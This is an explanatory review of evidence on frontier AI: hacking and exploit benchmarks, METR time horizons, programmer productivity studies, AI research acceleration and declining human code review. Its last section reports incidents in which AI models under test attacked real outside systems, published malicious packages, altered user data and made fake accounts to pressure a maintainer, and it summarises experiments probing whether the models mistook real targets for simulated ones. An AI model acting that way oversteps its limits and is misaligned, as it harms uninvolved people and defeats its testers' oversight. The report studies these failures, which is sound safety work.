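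Several of the index's benchmarks require a model to find a weakness as well as exploit it, and one tests defense, so the index doesn't measure exploitation alone. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from two benchmarks that give the model the flaw at the start. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of them. No other model did so with the same scaffold, though one did so twice with its own scaffold. In ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but academics led the work on both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team verified the results.

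Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organizations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, and a bigger search finds more flaws even if the model is no better. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, so the practical gain was unclear. It thought the model's advantage more likely lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

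### Tests by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested something closer to a whole attack. In a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", a model that already has access must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

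GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this to mean that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at "finding and exploiting software bugs". Security expert Bruce Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) described AISI's evaluation as a test of finding vulnerabilities alone. But getting through a weakly protected network is poor evidence that a model can spot an unknown flaw in a large body of code. AISI's shorter puzzles do require finding weaknesses, but they also require exploiting them, so their scores don't measure the two abilities separately either.

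Ten attempts were also too few to rank the models, since 3 and 2 successes differ by only about 0.5σ. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5's figure was now 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. People who had called the two models equal were mostly right about the early version. The gap between 6 and 3 successes is still only 1.4σ, so the exploit benchmarks are a better basis for comparison.

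### Evidence that other models can find flaws

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code on behalf of its developers. The model listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The developers accepted one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone.

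Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later release fixed 18 security flaws, none severe, after a community effort that followed the scan. The scan found at most one of them. This is only modest evidence against Mythos Preview being unusually good at finding flaws, because nobody has published how much computing the scan used.

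In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's best-known discoveries with eight small, cheap models. All eight detected a flaw that Anthropic had highlighted in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort, an author at AISLE, had an interest in the outcome because the company runs its own AI system for finding flaws. He also isolated the relevant code and supplied some context, which made the task far easier than searching an operating system.

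Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They had flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. If one piece of code in 1,000 contained a serious flaw and a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound ones, each real flaw would come with about 670 false alarms. The actual number would probably be lower, because repaired code looks more like flawed code than ordinary code does. Still, a model that recognizes a flaw when shown it may be of little use for finding flaws in unexamined code without a good way to check its reports.

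### How the test conditions differed

The tests gave models very different amounts of help and set different standards for success:

| Test | What the model had | Defenses | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's OpenBSD search | Source code, with the likeliest files first | Not relevant | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | A real, unknown flaw |
| ExploitBench | The flaw and its repair | On | 300 turns | Up to 16 levels of control |
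| ExploitGym | Source code and the flaw | Off | Two hours | Running forbidden code |
| "The Last Ones" | Access to the network | No active defenders | 100 million tokens | All 32 steps |
| Fort's small models | The flawed piece of code | Not relevant | One reply | Naming the flaw |
| curl scan | Source code | Not relevant | Unpublished | Developers' agreement |

The computing budget matters most for the strongest models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising as testers allowed more computing, with no sign of leveling off. AISI adds that recent models gain the most. This fits the joint test by three governments, where weaker models barely benefited from a higher budget. A low budget can therefore make a strong model look closer to weaker ones than it is.

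Grading rules also change the size of the lead. ExploitGym counts an attack only if it uses the intended flaw. If attacks through other flaws also count, the totals become 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6, and the ratio drops from about ten to about six. AISI later found cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations, so a success does not always demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

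False-alarm rates varied even more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. If each of the model's five reports on curl had also had a 90.6% chance of being right, one or none would have been right in only about 1 in 2,800 such scans.

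The most likely reason for the difference is that curl contains few flaws that are easy to find, so a larger share of the reports were wrong. The checking method probably mattered too. Anthropic looked mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, which software can confirm automatically by running the program. The curl scan found no memory errors and apparently relied on reading the code.

The model's severity ratings also looked better in Anthropic's first report, in April, when experts agreed exactly with 89% of 198 ratings. In the larger review, only 69% of the real flaws the model had rated as serious turned out to be serious. By the simple rule, the two figures are about 8σ apart, so the early sample was probably unrepresentative.

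Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it "fishy" that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had fixed 75. But repairs take two weeks on average, and many developers had a backlog. The reviewers' verdicts are better evidence of whether the flaws were real, although Anthropic chose the reviewers.

### Adding a second ability

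The results conflict much less once "cyber capability" is split into finding flaws and exploiting them. The exploit benchmarks show a large jump in exploiting flaws. The curl scan and Fort's experiment are about finding them, and Fort concedes that a model like Mythos Preview stands out at building complex attacks. Schneier's later objection was also only to the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The main remaining question is how many more flaws it finds for the same money.

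The distinction also affects whether the restriction made sense. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for limiting its release. The restriction could be justified if attackers struggle mostly to exploit flaws, even if every model can find them. But if finding flaws is the harder part for attackers, the danger was already present in models that anyone could use.

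Replacing one ability with two is like adding a parameter to a physical theory, and enough added parameters can reconcile any results. A statistical model with five separate abilities, one for each test, can always match five test scores perfectly. Fort already divides the work into five tasks: scanning, spotting a flaw, checking it, repairing it and exploiting it. Cosmologists have the same problem with dark energy. Letting it vary reduced the conflict over clumpiness mainly by making the predictions vaguer. The Bayesian evidence gives some protection, because an unnecessary parameter usually lowers it.

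A single ability might even be enough to explain the exploit results. An exploit, like a laboratory task, fails if one essential step fails. Suppose each step is as hard as triggering a flaw in CyberGym, where Opus 4.6 succeeded 67% of the time and Mythos Preview 83%. With ten independent steps, the chances of success are:

- Opus 4.6: 0.67^10 = 1.8%
- Mythos Preview: 0.83^10 = 15.5%

That would mean about 16 and 139 successes among ExploitGym's 898 flaws, close to the actual 15 and 157. This calculation is new and very rough, and it uses ten steps because that number fits Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses a revised CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6. With that score, matching Opus 4.6's ExploitGym result takes about 14 steps, and the prediction for Mythos Preview falls to about 70, less than half the actual number. One ability could therefore explain much of the jump, but whether it explains all of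 it depends on which CyberGym score is right.

The same arithmetic could explain another disagreement. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape* argues that recent models follow long-term trends, with no sudden jump. It cites a software-engineering benchmark on which scores rose about as much as researchers had forecast. Steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden rise in success on tasks that need many steps, so this view and the seven-month lead reported by Epoch AI could both be correct.

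### Later results

A second ability is worth adding if it predicts results that were not used to define it. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws predates the dispute. In March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Fort's concession about exploits came in April, before Anthropic published the model's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anyone who accepted both statements would have expected Mythos Preview to keep a large lead when testers supplied the flaw, and in May it did.

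Results from later models are consistent with this but provide a weaker test. Anthropic reports that a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both exploit benchmarks and the Firefox test, but a model that was better at everything would do so too.

If the ability to find flaws is more widespread, other models should also keep finding important ones. The curl release supports this, since SecurityWeek reports that AISLE's system found six of the flaws that curl's developers confirmed in 2026. AISI engineers also tested the institute's own systems for weaknesses with several leading models, and every model found something worth fixing.

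Mythos Preview seems better at finding flaws than some skeptics claim. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 and also took full control of ten programs. In a later test of this kind, which Epoch AI considers the closest thing to a measure of finding flaws, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. These tests don't settle whether Mythos Preview is better value for money, because it cost several times as much to use as Opus 4.6.

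Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This gap is much larger than the one in the crash tests. It could reflect a better model, a more thorough search or both, and Anthropic does not report how much computing power each search used.

Explaining the results may also require a third ability, keeping a long attack on course. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model was about four months behind the leading closed models on short puzzles and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI has few simulated networks, so it treats the second figure as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

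To compare fairly how well models find flaws, testers would hide known flaws in unfamiliar code, give each model the same amount of money, and count both the real flaws it found and its false alarms. They could then give every model the same flaws and measure separately how well it exploited them. If the models' ranking changed between the two parts by more than chance would explain, a single score could not describe their abilities. There would be no need to assume a second ability if the ranking stayed the same and the number of steps explained the size of the gaps.

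## AI research and software: long task horizons and smaller measured gains

Like hacking a network, speeding up AI research depends on how many steps a model can string together. In this threat model, which needs no attacker, models write code and run experiments for the company that built them, and each generation helps to build the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. New systems would then arrive faster than staff, outside testers or governments could examine them. Some people inside the companies share this worry. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

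The evidence conflicts on how fast AI is advancing in software and AI research. On the best-known test, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every few months. In studies of programmers at work, AI helps them write far more code but release only modestly more software. The leading laboratories also disagree about how much AI has sped up their own research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

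METR staff introduced the test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. **Human times.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
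2. **Model runs.** The model attempts each task six times, using a scaffold that METR chose on a separate set of practice tasks. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. **A fitted curve.** METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

4. **The 50% point.** When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

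A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

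In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that task horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That increase over 20 months implies one doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the fitted trend, but the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

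### How exact the horizons are

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's previous set had so few long tasks that the organisation called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The earlier Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours. Even if the five hours were exact, the simple rule applied to logarithms would put the two models only 1.4σ apart. (Because both models faced the same tasks, the real difference is probably more significant.)

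The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error that affects all models alike leaves the trend unchanged, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measured trend could still be too slow if METR's best contractors worked on the hardest tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

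Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI, a question of construct validity. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Early models' growth from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again, so the recent trend doesn't have this problem.

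These checks make it hard to dismiss the doubling as a statistical mistake, but they can't show whether longer horizons make people or laboratories more productive.

### Studies of programmers at work

Early experiments produced conflicting results even on whether AI helps. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with a tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

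*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

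The two results are 3.6σ apart by a new, rough calculation that treats "more tasks" and "less time per task" as equivalent measures of speed. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, and the trials also measured different things. METR's developers already knew their projects well and had high standards to meet, so they had less to gain from the tool's suggestions and more to correct in them. Company employees working on unfamiliar code could well benefit from the same tool.

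The slowdown was measured with tools that are now almost two years old, though people often quote it next to the time horizons, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* does. METR started a follow-up later in 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data on developer speed under research acceleration. In the follow-up, developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, although the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the follow-up likely underestimated the benefit.

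Later studies of much larger groups give clearer results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. But developers who had to double their output could split one change into two, so the company may not have gained twice as much working software.

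In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched similar developers among more than 100,000 on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

The gains were smaller at later stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports increases of 20% in releases and 741% in lines of code. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Lines of code are therefore a poor guide to how much useful software AI has added. However, developers chose when to adopt AI, and matching can't completely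 remove the differences between keen adopters and everyone else.

### A bottleneck calculation

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. An invented example shows how these work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it five times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. If f is coding's share of the time and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

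overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) = 1 / (0.60 + 0.08) = 1.47

A project that took 100 days now takes 68, of which coding accounts for eight. Speeding up coding further would help little, because even instant coding would leave 60 days of other work, for an overall speed-up of 1.67. To finish the project in half the original time, the company would also have to make the other work about 1.4 times faster.

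The example roughly matches the GitHub results. If coding became 2.8 times faster, in line with the 180% rise in commits, the project would become 1.35 times faster, which is close to the 30% rise in releases. The match is partly luck, since the 40% figure is invented and commits are a crude measure of speed.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. Another invented example uses this elasticity in a standard economic model that gives AI and human effort equal weight and holds human effort fixed. In that model, 2.8 times as much AI work raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The 26% limit is lower than the one above because people can't move the time they save on coding to the rest of the project.

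### What the laboratories report

AI research has its own bottlenecks, including computing power and the judgment to choose good experiments. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

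A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if research is getting harder. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as it did a year ago, and AI enables the same staff to do 1.5 times as much. Progress then continues at its old rate, but without AI it would have slowed. Kavukcuoglu's wording may also have been looser than that of a technical report.

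METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

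The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of analysis therefore adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out, as the choice of scaffold does for a benchmark score. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

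Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models rule out that pattern.

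METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast. But if coding were only 40% of the work, faster coding could make research at most 1.67 times as fast. So either coding is more than 40% of Anthropic's research, AI also speeds up other parts of it, or the estimate is too high.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some evidence that AI helps with more than coding. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Agents increasingly monitored experiments and solved technical problems. One team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers attended. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, though OpenAI also had more computing power. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the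 agents did. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, which mostly measure activity.

Staff surveys would not settle the matter, since the developers in METR's trial were wrong about their own speed even after finishing it. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a survey of how employees used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that accurate answers are hard to get in similar surveys.

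Forecasts based on these results can look like extra evidence when they aren't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, initially used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. In its November 10 update, the group concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The update appeared five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and if the update relies on that assessment, the two are one piece of evidence.

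### Grading and task selection

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Real projects also need code that other people can understand and maintain, so a maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, might reject a change that passes every test. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

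*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from Google and a second OpenAI report, published in November, on how agents perform in real research. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

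These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Critics told Naam that some real tasks may be impossible, such as when a researcher asks for a result that the data can't give. Such tasks have a large effect on horizons measured at a high success threshold. The table below is a new calculation for an invented model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. It assumes that a fixed share of tasks fails regardless of length, because they are impossible or because a maintainer would reject the result.

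| Share of tasks that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

Losing 15% of tasks makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, even though the model is as good as before at everything else. Losing 19% would produce a 32-fold gap, almost as large as the one Naam found for OpenAI. Comparing 50% horizons would be much fairer.

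Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Impossible tasks can't explain this, because in this calculation a fixed share of failures shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. A change in the tasks might explain it, since OpenAI reports that researchers gave agents more complex work as the agents improved. That would hold down the success rate even among tasks of similar length.

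Success on OpenAI's in-house tasks also differs from success on METR's test, where the model works alone. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR also measures human time with contractors who are new to a project. An insider might need far less time for the same work, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could be a two-hour task on OpenAI's.

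Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks whose answers software can check, and METR's tasks tend to be of this kind. METR has therefore started testing judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last. For now, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a model could direct a research program.

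Model age explains less of the disagreement than grading and task selection do. It is a good reason to disregard the 2025 slowdown, and the increase in commits rose from 40% to 180% with newer tools. But it does not explain the gap between commits and releases, which came from the same developers using the same tools, or the gap between the Google and METR reports on the two laboratories, which appeared within weeks of each other. Newer models could still shrink both gaps.

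### Human review falls behind

The threat model has a second part, which is that people lose the ability to check AI's work. This could happen without any great speed-up in research. In He and colleagues' study, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Together these figures imply about nine times as many changes that no person had reviewed:

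(3.1 × 0.32) / (1 × 0.11) = 9.0

The remaining reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. AI reviewed 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%, and the company began to approve some automatically. AI reviewers may catch many mistakes, but they will miss errors that come from blind spots they share with the models that wrote the code. The steady share of reversed changes is only partly reassuring, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem.

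*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared after the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. These contributors' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of their low rate is unrelated to AI.

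These are public projects, and the leading laboratories may review their own code more carefully. But the results weaken the assumption that oversight is safe as long as research speeds up only modestly. In the bottleneck example, the 60 days that AI doesn't shorten include time for review. A company in a hurry can cut that time by reviewing less, and its research would then look faster because its oversight was weaker.

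Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed this threshold already. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the other teams. It could then compare how many useful results each team produced with the same computing power, and how much of the new code someone other than its author could explain.

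## Attacks on real systems during tests, and models that recognise a test

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real targets while testers were measuring their hacking skills. Working alone for hours on practice exercises, they broke into outside companies' systems and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. Investigators have since tried to find out whether the models mistook real targets for simulated ones or would have attacked them anyway. Attacks in a simulated test are a fair warning about a model's behavior in the world only if the model would also attack targets it knew were real.

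### Four incidents at Anthropic

Four of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment explains that the instructions told each model it had no internet access, but an error in a partner company's setup left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

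| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into one company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered user data at a company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
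| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside system when it could not quit an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this diagnosis in September and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning, which is a tendency to discount evidence that the surroundings are real, and recklessness, which is a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

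For the main evidence of bias, researchers took all the results that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

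Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. An unbiased reader who trusted that statement would also have discounted some signs of a real network. The statement doesn't fully excuse the model, though, because it spent most of the run dealing with services that an exercise was unlikely to include.

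Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's output contained signs that the model represented its surroundings as real. Such tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

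AISI had deliberately connected the models it was testing to the internet to test their full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that, as far as AISI knew, nobody was harmed. At the time, AISI was uncertain to what extent the model had recognized that its targets were real people.

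Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's July report covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and describes three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The two rates are compatible because Anthropic's rate covers many models and tests, including runs that never came near an outside system, while AISI's covers one model on two exercises with an open connection. One in 23,500 would therefore greatly understate the chance of Mythos 5 attacking an outsider under AISI's conditions.

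### Mistake or disposition

On one explanation, the models had a mistaken belief about their setting and would have stopped if they had known the truth. On the other, they have a disposition to pursue a task whether or not the harm is real. The explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | Mistaken belief | Disposition to pursue the task |
|---|---|---|
| Make it clearer that the target is real | Attacks fall as the belief changes | Attacks continue |
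| Ask the model about the target | Its answers match its actions | Its answers and actions can differ |
| Examine its errors of reasoning | They point in both directions | They favor carrying on |

A mixture is also possible. If a drive to finish the task influences what the model concludes, the model will explain away ambiguous evidence but may still stop when the evidence is clear.

Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with the evidence edited. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and adding signs of a real system raised that to 88%. With or without those signs, it went on acting outside the exercise about 45% of the time. A mistaken belief can't explain this, because the behavior stayed the same when the stated belief changed.

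However, in every rerun, one line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model does not pursue a task literally regardless of the facts.

Reminders of the exercise's limits soon lost much of their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when three turns of its own work had followed the reminder.

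The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about whether it had permission, rather than about whether the company was real. In its answers to follow-up questions, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Adding a record of a long-established business hardly changed how often it contacted the company's system (67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record). A warning that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, most of which was only reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

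The internal research model's behaviour did depend on whether it believed the setting was real. Researchers reran the test from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company, and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The model stopped in every rerun where the opening said the setting was real, and in none where the opening said it was simulated. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a way to abandon the task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work. The exercises were partly at fault in these two cases, because they had become impossible to complete and offered no working way to quit.

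### The UK replay

AISI published its own experiments in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words, such as "personas" for real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

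They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer.

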